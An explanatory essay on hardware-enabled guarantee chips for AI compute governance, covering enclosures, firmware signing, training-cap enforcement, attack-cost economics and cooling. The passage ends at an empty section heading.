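# How secure and verifiable AI chips with built-in guarantees can become, and where each level would let them be used

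## Guaranteeable chips and the question left open in 2024

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Training is the long computation that sets an AI model's internal numbers, called its weights. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators wired together. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model. A guaranteeable chip is an accelerator with extra hardware that can prove to an outsider that the chip has been used within agreed rules, or can block any use that would break them.

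AI is hard to govern through trained models because they are files, which are easy to copy and hard to find, and the same model may serve harmless and harmful ends. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting the controls in chips, which are physical objects, because very few firms can make accelerators and training a frontier model takes a huge number of them. Within one country, a government might simply require cloud companies to report what their customers run. Rival governments may have no inspector they would both allow to look that closely, since the inspector would see commercial and military secrets along with any violations. The proposed hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would take the inspector's place. It is "flexible" because software updates can change the rules after the chips have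 left the factory.

### Signatures, firmware and attestation

Firmware is the low-level code that controls a device's basic functions. A chip that accepts any firmware can't enforce rules, because the chip holder (whoever has physical possession of it) could load a version with the rules removed. The usual defence is a digital signature. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short code, the signature, from a file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file and was made with the private key. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A device with secure boot runs this check each time it starts and only runs firmware that passes.

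The check needs a starting point that the chip holder cannot replace. This is the root of trust, a small piece of hardware that holds keys and the first code to run. The same hardware makes possible attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity, its software or what it has computed. The verifier, the party that relies on the chip's guarantee and does not trust the chip holder, checks the signature with the public key. Attestation is reliable only if the private key stays inside the chip, because a chip holder who extracts it can sign any statement and the signature will pass the verifier's check.

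Confidential computing is a commercial technology that combines these parts. Processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and more recently Nvidia's accelerators, can isolate a customer's workload from the machine's owner and attest to the customer that the isolation is in place. Petrie and colleagues described flexHEG as an improved and extended form of confidential computing. The extension is considerable, because confidential computing can produce evidence of what a machine ran but doesn't stop the owner from running something else without it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025) also noted that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

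### How a chip would enforce a cap on training

Suppose several states agree to cap training runs at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up a training run. The number of FLOP is a rough proxy for how capable the resulting model will be. Each accelerator would share its housing with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor, which Petrie and colleagues called the secure processor in 2024 and renamed in 2025. A few lines of the guarantee processor's firmware would set the cap.

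The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, so that instructions and data have to pass through the guarantee processor or through a buffer it can read. This arrangement is called an interlock. The interlock can monitor the accelerator's inputs and outputs without access to its design, which is a trade secret, so nobody has to trust the accelerator. The guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne suggested giving it enough computing power to double-check one of the 192 processing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

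Counting operations on a single chip is fairly easy, but a large training run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and a single running total counts some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back labeled "3,000". If A adds that to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations when only 3,000 took place. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed. The log is sent with the data, and the receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log and keeps the higher figure where both logs list the same chip. The sum of the entries is then the amount of computation that could have influenced the result. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the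 gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

These logs, or "receipts", are useless if the chip holder can edit them as they pass between chips. The guarantee processors therefore encrypt the traffic and attach a code that reveals any change. The overhead looks tolerable, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take around 3% of the chip's computing power.

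The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would carry the total past 10^26 FLOP. Alternatively, it could block nothing and only issue a signed certificate that a given model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact number or anything about the method. Verifying past training with a certificate requires protection against undetected tampering, whereas enforcing a limit on future training requires a chip that stops working before its holder can remove the rule.

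A developer could evade the cap by stopping just below it, exporting the partly trained model, and feeding it back in as if it were new training data, which would restart the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne proposed either that an auditor vouch for data entering the system, or that large amounts of unexplained data be held for a period such as three months. They estimated that reaching 10^27 FLOP in instalments would then take ten rounds and at least 30 months. It would be harder to stop a developer from training several networks, each under the cap, and then joining them into one system that routes each question to the network best suited to it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conceded in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the chips would have no straightforward way to detect this. They expected the smaller networks to perform worse than one large network, and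 suggested setting the limits lower to allow for this method. Because the gap is in the rule itself, it would remain even if nobody could break into the chip.

The secure enclosure, a housing around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor, is meant to protect them from physical attack. Without it, a chip holder with good tools could reset the counter, cut the interlock out of the data path or read out the private key. In the 2024 design, the enclosure contains sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in its wall whose electrical properties change if something pierces it. When the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, perhaps by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses across it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

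Rules also need to change, and whoever can change them controls the chip. The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. With five states and a threshold of four, no single state could loosen or tighten the cap alone. Petrie and Aarne wrote out the procedure in a few lines of code. It computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, checks each signature against the list of authorised signers, counts each signer only once, and accepts the firmware when the count reaches *k*. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement, and an update could also change the list of signers.

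A chip holder who dislikes an update could still decline to install it. The designers therefore propose a licence that expires, after three months in their example. Without a new licence, the chip stops or falls back to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. The design relies on an expiring licence because the chip holder controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to shut down. The fallback rules protect the chip holder against signers who abuse their power, so the signers must not be able to change them on their own. A security flaw in those rules would therefore be permanent unless the chip holder agreed to a repair.

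### The question in the interim report

None of this requires new science, as Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple said in their interim report of 23 August 2024. They believed that guaranteeable chips would be feasible to build, but were "uncertain about the level of security and verifiability that will be achievable". They added that this level would determine which contexts the chips were suitable for.

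The bracket changes the question from whether the chips would be secure to whether they would be secure enough for a particular use. A regulator who supervises domestic companies may manage with modest protection, since a company would have trouble hiding a major effort to defeat it. A state that stakes its safety on a rival's chips needs far more. The report's executive summary adds that it is unclear whether the mechanism can become secure enough "without excessive impact on the price-performance of the overall package", which would have to remain good enough for data centres to want the chips.

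Petrie and colleagues set out ten properties that a complete design must have and eight practical constraints, and briefly assessed each. Most of the assessments are optimistic. Ordinary microprocessors could run the rules, the *k*-of-*n* update process is possible with known cryptography, and existing accelerators already contain some of the encryption hardware. The assessments are less optimistic about three of the required properties, and most of the doubt concerns those three.

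Resistance to physical tampering is the clearest case. The report gives two versions of the objective. Ideally, nobody could defeat the enclosure even with the chip in their hands; failing that, the attack should cost too much per chip to be worth doing. Enclosures of the required kind have protected small cryptographic processors for over twenty years, and the authors thought engineers could probably adapt them to the heat and cabling of an accelerator. Based on public evidence, they also judged the best enclosures very difficult to defeat, but they could not say whether a nation-state could do it, or how much it would then cost to attack each additional chip.

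The assessment of non-invasive attacks is vaguer. These attacks leave the enclosure intact and go through its legitimate openings, for instance by exploiting a firmware bug or stealing the keys that authorise updates. According to the assessment, security against them would depend on the details of the implementation. It points to red-teaming (friendly experts attack the system), formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification) and bug bounties. These methods find flaws but don't provide an estimate of how many remain, and a single remaining flaw may compromise every chip of the same kind.

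Verifiable integrity means that the parties can confirm for themselves that the system is what it claims to be. The report calls this "potentially possible", about the weakest endorsement in the assessment. It is difficult because a state may have to rely on a chip from a rival's factory, where someone could have hidden a malicious circuit among billions of legitimate ones. The report suggests publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. It also suggests field-programmable gate arrays, chips with a uniform structure whose circuits are set only when someone loads a configuration, which outsiders can audit. A third option is to have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority vote. The report raises a related doubt about access to data. The guarantee processor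 could probably read the accelerator's memory and usage figures, but it was unclear how far anyone should trust those readings.

A prototype was under way at the time, using off-the-shelf parts and costing less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements, so even a complete success would have shown that the functions work together but would not have resolved the three doubts.

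### A memo that allowed no bypass

In the same month, a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a very different standard. It requires flexibility without new hardware, and "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without destroying the device, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering. These two requirements are meant to distinguish flexHEG from other proposals of its type.

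The memo argues that deterrence may not be enough. Most laws work by punishing people afterwards, but a violation that led to a catastrophe might leave nobody in a position to punish it, and states that suspect each other of preparing one will race despite the threat of punishment. Each state therefore needs high confidence that no other has the technical option of breaking the rules. The memo lists as another advantage that such chips would need no central register, location tracking or human inspections.

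Those two features are connected because, without inspections, the enclosure has to provide all the protection, as no one will check it later for signs of tampering. The memo also sets a single pass-or-fail standard rather than different levels of security for different contexts. The interim report kept a version of the strong goal, with chips "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries", but it allowed random inspections as a supplement and considered weaker designs that could be ready sooner. It makes sense to ask how secure the chips can become, and where each level of security would be enough, only under this looser view.

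### What changed in 2025

The full version came out in three parts in April 2025. It was commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Ammann and Dalrymple were working when the interim report was published. Petrie and colleagues wrote the overview, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the part on engineering. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers uses between states, including the non-technical conditions for international trust in the devices.

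The claim that some variant of the proposal is technically feasible appeared in almost the same words in 2024 and 2025, but the sentence after it changed. In 2024, that sentence called for research into whether the chips could be secure enough at a reasonable cost. In 2025, it warned that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and on the sophistication of the rules.

An appendix to the overview goes further and gives up the original vision, which it credits to Dalrymple. In that vision, the chips enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by themselves, with no software bugs and no vulnerability to tampering. No authority therefore needs to know who owns a chip or where it is. Petrie and colleagues now thought key aspects of this were probably infeasible, both technically and politically, at least in early versions. A chip cannot measure malicious intent. States might feel that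 binding rules infringe on their sovereignty. A promise that future updates will never add surveillance would need a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor", an underlying layer of firmware that nobody can ever correct, and signers willing to bind themselves.

Their most damaging objection is that the vision works only if the rule-checking, the updates and the tamper protection are all essentially flawless. They found it implausible that anyone could justify such trust in a technology before it had been widely used, and concluded that occasional physical inspections would probably be necessary in practice at first. Inspectors need a list of owners and locations, which brings back the register that the memo's proposal was meant to avoid. The 2025 version therefore treats chips that only verify, and enforce nothing, as a major option in their own right.

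The assessment of the enclosure also became more pessimistic. The interim report had found it unclear whether nation-states could defeat the best enclosures, but Petrie and Aarne wrote that they "can likely compromise" the best current ones. Petrie and Aarne cited no new break of a leading device and noted that no one had publicly broken those with the highest certification, so they seem to have read much the same evidence more soberly. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the overview's executive summary, which still describes a "tamper-proof enclosure" and calls for robustness against states. The two are compatible only if the summary describes a goal and the engineering part describes the present, and a reader who stops at the summary could easily miss the difference.

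Petrie and Aarne also replaced the memo's absolute test with a different one. They argued that a flexHEG system is secure enough when the expense and risk of breaking it outweigh the gain for most actors in most circumstances. Inspections, intelligence services and whistleblowers add to the risk of being caught. For a chip holder who needs thousands of unrestricted accelerators, the deciding factor is the cost of breaking each chip after the first, which Petrie and Aarne called difficult to estimate.

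## What it means for a chip to be secure to a given level

A claim that a chip is secure means little unless it specifies the attack, because an enclosure that stops a thief with a drill may fail against a national laboratory. A security level specifies the attacker's skill and budget, their physical access to the chip, the time they have, and the number of chips they need to break.

*Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes an early attempt by IBM, in 1991, to grade attackers by skill and budget. The three classes were clever outsiders with moderately sophisticated equipment, knowledgeable insiders with specialised training, and funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. Anderson considers these classes dated because outsiders can now rent the equipment of a funded organisation. A focused ion beam workstation, which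 can cut and rewire circuits at a scale of tens of nanometres, costs about a hundred dollars an hour. People skilled in reverse engineering remain scarce, so a budget figure alone would understate how hard some attacks are.

An attacker's access can range from sending commands over a network to owning the chip. Anderson considers the service engineer the hardest opponent for a bank that keeps its keys in a security module, because an engineer who visits twice could switch off the alarms on the first visit and copy the keys on the second. The holder of a guaranteeable chip has access to it at all times, and can also buy spare chips and destroy them to learn how the enclosure works before opening the ones they want to use.

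Attackers have limited time to break a chip's security because accelerators become outdated. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of accelerators drops out of frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one is launched. An attack that takes a decade to develop would therefore come too late for frontier training, though the old chips would still be useful for smaller jobs. Attackers would have more time if the world's stock of computing power grew more slowly.

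The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on their goal. Copying confidential data may require breaking only one device, but Petrie and Aarne expect that a chip holder trying to escape licensing restrictions might have to modify thousands or millions.

A complete security level might be that a chip withstands 20 specialists with $5 million of equipment, 50 sample chips to destroy, and two years to unlock 1,000 more (the figures are invented). The usual phrase "secure against nation-states" describes only the attacker's skill and budget, and only roughly. A chip can also be highly secure against drilling but weak against malicious firmware, so its overall level is its level against the easiest attack available.

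### Tamper-evident, tamper-responsive and tamper-proof

Every enclosure resists tampering to some degree, in that opening it takes work. An international technical specification (ISO/IEC 2015) lists this resistance separately from tamper-evident and tamper-responding defences, which depend on what happens once someone gets in.

When someone opens a tamper-evident enclosure, it keeps a mark that a later inspection can find. This is enough for a regulator who can inspect a company's data centres and punish it for tampering. If the company had opened 1% of its chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one opened chip. The company could report a few opened chips as lost, but hardly thousands. The arithmetic assumes that inspectors recognise the mark and that nobody can repair it. *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), a retired draft from the American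 standards institute NIST, requires individually identifiable seals at its higher levels so that a broken seal is harder to swap for a new one. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.

Tamper evidence is not enough against a state that expels the inspectors and uses its chips openly, because the broken seals would only prove a violation that the state no longer denies.

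A tamper-responsive device detects interference at once and erases its secrets or disables itself. Erasing the secrets is enough to stop a thief who steals a server to get an encrypted model, because the model can't be decrypted without them. It may not stop a chip holder who wants the computing power, because the accelerator could still work once the holder has wired around the guarantee processor. To stop that holder, the device has to destroy the accelerator's ability to calculate.

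Petrie and Aarne examined a possible way around this, in which breaking the enclosure would erase a secret that the accelerator needs to run. The device would derive a key from measurements of physical quirks in its own enclosure, a technique called a physically unclonable function. Any damage to the enclosure would change the measurements and so destroy the key. If that key protected the accelerator's firmware, an opened chip would have no firmware to run. But an attacker who obtained a working copy of the firmware just once could revive every opened chip, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak one.

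Even a tamper response that destroys the chip cannot stop an attack that never triggers the sensors, such as one through a firmware bug. The response can also fail without anyone knowing, which may be why NIST insists in its draft that tamper response is no substitute for tamper evidence. Sensitive sensors can also cause false alarms. Anderson notes that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so a device that reacts to freezing may not survive delivery. His group bought security modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived. With a self-destructing accelerator, each false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

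A chip is tamper-proof if tampering with it never succeeds. That would be enough for the scheme in the 2024 memo, which had no inspections and no register of owners. It would not be enough if the manufacturer had hidden a backdoor in the chip, because an attacker could use the backdoor without tampering. No test can establish that a chip is tamper-proof. A test can show only that particular people failed in the time they had. For example, Anderson and his students attacked the hardware of an IBM security module between 2000 and 2005 and failed.

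### What the existing scales measure

Petrie and colleagues suggested adapting the certification process of FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store keys and encrypt data. The standard came into force in September 2019 and has four levels. A summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) gives the physical requirements:

- Level 1 requires production-grade components and nothing more.
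- Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and a tamper response for covers and doors. The module must also either guard against abnormal temperatures and voltages or pass tests under those conditions.
- Level 4 requires a tamper-responsive envelope, a built-in guard against abnormal conditions, and measures against faults that an attacker induces on purpose.

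NIST calls these levels "increasing, qualitative". They specify which protections a module must have, but not how many hours or dollars an attacker would need to break it. ISO/IEC (2012), the international standard that FIPS 140-3 refers to, relates its four levels to the sensitivity of the data and to the setting, from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". The steps between levels are uneven. According to Anderson, IBM's engineers proposed six levels, and the government kept the lowest three and made the sixth its Level 4, which left a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4. Experts could often break Level 3 devices easily, and many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial level "3.5".

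The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, rates a product by how difficult it is to attack. Evaluators give points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, and the attacker's knowledge of the design and access to the product. The total is the "attack potential", and a product passes at a given level if the evaluators find no workable attack that scores at or below that level. For smart cards, evaluators score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. Separate scores are close to what an AI chip with built-in guarantees needs, especially since the attacker usually holds the smart card too. But evaluators then add the two scores, so an attack that is very hard to find but trivial to repeat can get the same total as one that is moderately hard at both stages. The scheme's general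 scale also stops far below what a state could do. An attack that takes a team of experts from several fields more than six months already scores above the range the scheme calls "high".

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale of five security levels for AI. Each level is defined by the attackers that an AI developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights. Level 1 covers amateurs. Level 4 covers the standard operations of leading state agencies, with about 100 people, a year of work and $10 million. Level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. This is the most explicit of the three scales about attackers' skill, budget and time.

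None of them transfers directly to an accelerator held by a state. In RAND's levels, and in most uses of FIPS 140-3, the owner wants the protection to work and supplies its own guards, cameras and background checks. Under NIST's draft, Level 1 modules are appropriate where the surroundings provide the physical security. If the owner is the attacker, that physical security protects the attack and keeps inspectors out.

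FIPS 140-3 was also written to protect secrets. When a Level 4 module in NIST's draft detects an intrusion, it erases its unencrypted keys and passwords, but the draft doesn't require it to stop working permanently. An accelerator could therefore meet the highest level's physical requirements and still be useful to someone who broke it open for its computing power.

The size and heat of AI accelerators are a further obstacle. Anderson puts the typical smart card chip at no more than 25 square millimetres. Petrie and colleagues calculated that an accelerator of 820 square millimetres giving off 700 watts would run about 42°C hotter than the air outside if all its heat had to pass through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. The 42°C difference may be tolerable, but the alternatives involve openings for air or pipes for liquid, and each opening gives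 an attacker a possible way in. Data cables also have to cross the wall, and high temperatures may upset the calibration of the sensors. Even if engineers solve these problems, a certificate for a small, cool device would be weak evidence of how well the new enclosure resists attack.

The last difficulty is that an attacker may need to defeat many chips. FIPS 140-3 doesn't measure how much harder it is to open a thousand modules than one. RAND's scale is about theft, where one success is usually enough. A state that wants to train a large model on restricted chips has to defeat thousands of them, and the cost of doing so has to be calculated separately.

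### When breaking the chips pays

Let *F* be the fixed cost of developing an attack, *m* the marginal cost of applying it to each chip, and *v* the value to the attacker of each unlocked chip. Breaking *N* chips costs *F* + *mN* and brings in *vN*. The attack pays when *vN* is greater than *F* + *mN*, which is the same as

*N* > *F* / (*v* − *m*).

If *m* is equal to *v* or higher, the attack loses money on every chip and never pays at any scale.

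The same chip can be secure enough for one customer and not for another, depending on how many chips each has. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developing an attack costs $20 million, applying it costs $5,000 per chip, and an unlocked chip is worth $30,000. The attacker gains $25,000 per chip before the development cost, so the break-even point is 800 chips. A buyer with 500 chips would spend $22.5 million to unlock chips worth $15 million, and would do better to obey the rules. A buyer with 10,000 would spend $70 million to unlock chips worth $300 million.

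The value *v* is easy to overestimate. It is how much more the chip is worth without its rules than with them, so it is small if the rules rarely stop the holder from doing what they want. It also can't exceed the extra cost of getting an equivalent unrestricted chip elsewhere, for example from a smuggler.

For large buyers, the marginal cost matters more than the fixed cost. Doubling *F* to $40 million moves the break-even point from 800 chips to 1,600, while raising *m* to $25,000 moves it to 4,000. To deter the buyer of 10,000 chips, the designers would have to raise either the fixed cost to $250 million or the marginal cost from $5,000 to $28,000. It therefore matters a great deal that Petrie and Aarne could not estimate the cost of breaking each further chip. A laboratory that spends a year breaking one chip learns something about *F* but may learn very little about *m*.

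A tamper response can greatly raise *m* without making each attempt more work. Suppose each attempt costs $5,000, but half of them trigger the response and ruin a chip that costs $30,000 to replace. The average attempt then costs $20,000, and because only half succeed, each unlocked chip costs $40,000. That is more than the chip is worth, so no attacker can profit. At a success rate of 90%, each unlocked chip would cost only about $8,900, and the break-even point would be around 950 chips. A tamper response that usually fails therefore adds little protection, but one that works even half the time can make the attack unprofitable. The attacker's success rate should be among the first things a test measures.

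Unlocking each chip also takes machine time. If the whole $5,000 were spent on workstation time at Anderson's figure of $100 an hour, each chip would take 50 hours. Unlocking 10,000 chips would then keep 57 workstations running day and night for a year. A state could buy the machines, but it would also have to staff them and, if the operation was secret, hide them.

The same calculation can include the chance of being caught, expressed as an expected penalty. With the original figures, a 10% risk of a $200 million fine adds $20 million to the cost of the attack and doubles the break-even point to 1,600 chips. This is why Petrie and Aarne counted inspections and whistleblowers as part of the system's security.

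The example is too favourable to the defender, because the buyer of 500 chips stays honest only if they would have to develop the attack alone. Twenty such buyers, with 10,000 chips between them, could share the cost. They could also pay a specialist. In the late 1990s, some makers of forged pay-television cards hired commercial laboratories to reverse-engineer the genuine cards. The relevant *N* is then the number of chips held by everyone who could use the attack, so limiting each buyer's purchases gives less protection than the formula suggests.

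### Where the calculation fails

The formula works best for a commercial buyer who wants cheap computing power. It is a poor guide when the attacker wants to steal a single model. If the weights are worth $500 million to the thief, an attack that costs $20 million to develop pays for itself on the first chip. The cost of breaking each additional chip is irrelevant because the thief needs only one. Protection has to come from making the first break difficult and limiting what the thief gains from it. Anderson illustrates the second point by comparing smart cards. Pay-television cards often shared one secret key, so a pirate who broke one card could forge any number of them, while breaking a bank card gives access to only one account. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal confirming that it is working normally, and that someone investigate any accelerator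 that stops sending it. The investigation may come too late to save the model, but it would keep a chip that a thief has tampered with from returning to service.

Money is also the wrong measure of security against some attackers. A state that believes its survival depends on advanced AI will not calculate what each unlocked chip is worth, and $20 million is one-fiftieth of the budget RAND assumes for the most capable attackers. Petrie and Aarne argue that imperfect protection can still deter such states, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with discouraging secret violations through surprise inspections. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection regime, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after signing it. To judge security against such a state, it would be more useful to know how many months the state would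 need to unlock enough chips for a large training run, and whether other states would notice in time to respond.

The formula is most misleading for a scalable attack, one that works cheaply on every chip of the same kind once somebody has developed it. A firmware flaw might allow this. If *m* falls from $5,000 to almost nothing, the break-even point in the example drops only from 800 chips to 667, but the attacker no longer needs 57 workstations or a year to use them, and loses no chips. The method is also easy to pass on. Once it has leaked, other chip holders can use it without paying the $20 million, so *F* is close to zero for them too, and unlocking is as worthwhile for someone with five chips as for someone with 10,000.

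## Protecting a chip from the people who hold it

The cost of breaking each chip depends largely on its secure enclosure, unless a firmware flaw lets an attacker bypass it. The enclosure has to detect an intruder and respond irreversibly before the intruder reaches the guarantee processor or its keys. Today's accelerators offer little to build on. Even Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-evident way to record how its holder uses it, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

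### How an enclosure notices an intruder

The classic sensor is a thin conductor that runs back and forth through the wall of the enclosure, with the passes too close together for a drill to fit between them. A circuit inside the enclosure continuously passes a small current through the conductor and measures its resistance. A drill that cuts the conductor stops the current. Damage that makes two loops touch shortens the current's path, so the resistance falls. Other designs measure capacitance, the charge the conductor stores at a given voltage, which changes if something bends the conductor or breaks off a part.

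Some attacks don't require breaking through the physical barrier around the chip. Extreme cold can make memory chips keep their contents after the power goes off, and a laser pulse or a brief dip in voltage can make a processor skip a security check. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose adding sensors for lasers, radiation, voltage, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. They would also let several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one circuit.

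The sensors need power at all times, including in a warehouse or on a lorry, so the enclosure has a battery. If the battery fails while external power is off, the device has to respond as if someone had tampered with it, because nobody can know what happened while the sensors were off. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power triggers the tamper response, so a flat battery could destroy a working accelerator. Mounting the battery outside the enclosure would make it easier to replace.

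A mesh has to wrap around everything it protects, which is awkward for something as large as a server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tested an alternative that needs only a closed metal case with two antennas inside. Radio waves from one antenna bounce off the walls and components before they reach the other, and the pattern that arrives is a fingerprint of the case and its contents. The system records this fingerprint when the case is sealed, then keeps measuring and raises an alarm if the pattern differs from the original by more than a threshold. Working out which objects would produce a given pattern is practically infeasible, so an attacker can't easily rearrange the contents to hide a probe.

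In tests, a robot lowered metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box about 60 centimetres long, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. Detection was harder in a working Dell server, because its fans moved and its temperature changed with the workload. For ten days, the system reliably detected a needle 1 millimetre thick in that server at a depth of 40 millimetres, almost half of the server's 90-millimetre height.

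The radio system can also have blind spots far from the antennas, and a plastic or glass tool would disturb the waves less than a metal one. Its big advantage over a mesh is that a technician can open the case, close it and record a new fingerprint.

A physically unclonable function would remove the need for the battery by deriving the device's key from the enclosure's wall. Apart from the risk that leaked firmware could revive opened chips, Petrie and Aarne see two weaknesses in such unpowered enclosures. Deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond, so a fast attack could be over before the device detects the damage. The key also passes through ordinary wires and registers when the device uses it, and an attacker with fine enough probes might read it there. The designer would have to place those wires where nobody can reach them without destroying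 the wall. Petrie and Aarne describe the principle but give no test results.

### How the enclosure responds

The device stores the keys in memory that needs constant power from the battery, and it deletes them as soon as a sensor is triggered. Destroying the accelerator, the other half of the response, is harder, and Petrie and Aarne discuss three ways to do it.

The first uses antifuses, tiny gaps in a circuit that a high voltage turns into permanent connections. The chip's designers would scatter thousands or millions of them across the accelerator, and closing them would disable nearby circuits, such as those that do multiplication. Nearby capacitors would store enough energy to close the antifuses even if the attacker had cut the power. Petrie and colleagues did not determine whether an automated ion beam could repair the damage quickly. Antifuses also have to be designed into the chip,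 so they can't be added to accelerators already in use.

Larger capacitors could instead send a damaging surge through vital parts of the chip. This needs only a simple extra circuit outside the accelerator die (the piece of silicon that does the computing), so it would suit existing hardware. The most drastic option is nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures when a small electrical pulse ignites it. It would leave no doubt that the chip was destroyed, but it would complicate manufacturing, and a badly designed version would be a fire risk in a building with thousands of accelerators.

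Anyone who can set off a chip's self-destruct mechanism remotely can use it as a weapon. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues therefore keep tamper detection and response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message to the chip can trigger them. Without this separation, an enemy who found one flaw in the processor's firmware might destroy a country's accelerators all at once.

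### The record of certified devices

By Petrie and Aarne's count, four devices on the market in April 2025 had the highest FIPS rating, Level 4. They came from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. IBM's 4767, for example, is a card that plugs into a server and performs cryptographic operations with keys that never leave the card. Staat and colleagues report that it has a mesh, voltage sensors and temperature sensors. Making such cards takes many intricate steps and intensive quality control. Staat and colleagues also describe a Level 3 key-storage module from Amazon, whose documentation mentions a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that erases the keys.

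Little else is public about the Level 4 devices, because manufacturers treat secrecy as part of the protection. Nobody has publicly broken one of the four. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM card, the 4758, using commands that the card's software accepted, without having to open the enclosure. The enclosures' good record therefore doesn't show that the devices can resist attacks that bypass the enclosure.

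It also comes from small, cool devices, whereas an accelerator runs hot, exchanges huge amounts of data with its neighbours and breaks down fairly often.

### Getting the heat out

The interim report's heat calculation uses the standard formula for heat flowing straight through a slab:

temperature difference = *P* × *L* / (*k* × *A*)

*P* is the heat in watts, *L* the thickness of the slab, *A* its area, and *k* its thermal conductivity, which is about 401 watts per metre per degree for copper. With 700 watts, 2 centimetres of copper and a chip of 820 square millimetres, the temperature difference across the copper is 700 × 0.02 / (401 × 0.00082), or 42.6°C. Petrie and colleagues gave it as 42°C. If the outside of the wall is at 20°C, the chip reaches about 62°C.

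Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, 70% more than the older chip, but spreads that heat over two dies side by side. A lithography machine can't print a die larger than about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the two dies together cover at most 1,716 square millimetres. The temperature difference across the same wall is then at least 35°C, so the B200 is slightly easier to cool than the older chip.

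| Chip | Heat | Area | Layer | Temperature difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report's example | 700 W | 820 mm² | 2 cm of copper | 43°C |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 1,716 mm² | 2 cm of copper | 35°C |
| Invented successor to the B200 | 2,000 W | 1,716 mm² | 2 cm of copper | 58°C |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 1,716 mm² | 0.1 mm of plastic | 350°C |

The main difficulty, shown in the last row, is that a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick blocks heat far more than 2 centimetres of copper does. Copper conducts heat about 2,000 times better than ordinary plastic. A security mesh needs insulation around its wires, so if the mesh has to lie between the chip and its cooler, the insulation must be extremely thin or conduct heat well.

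The formula is only a rough guide. It leaves out the thermal resistance where two surfaces meet and the temperature difference between the wall and the coolant, both of which make the chip hotter. It also leaves out the sideways spread of heat in a copper block, which makes the chip cooler. Without these corrections, the B200 would be at 75°C or more if the outside of the wall were at 40°C.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure. Coolant pipes could then pass through the wall, perhaps with a protective layer over each opening that is permeable to the liquid. Or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe would enter the enclosure. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a wall of metal-coated foam that would let air through but block a straight tool, with a radio system to detect changes in the foam's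 shape. The closed loop seems safest because it needs no opening for coolant, but it adds pumps and joints that nobody can repair without opening the enclosure.

### Cables, repairs and false alarms

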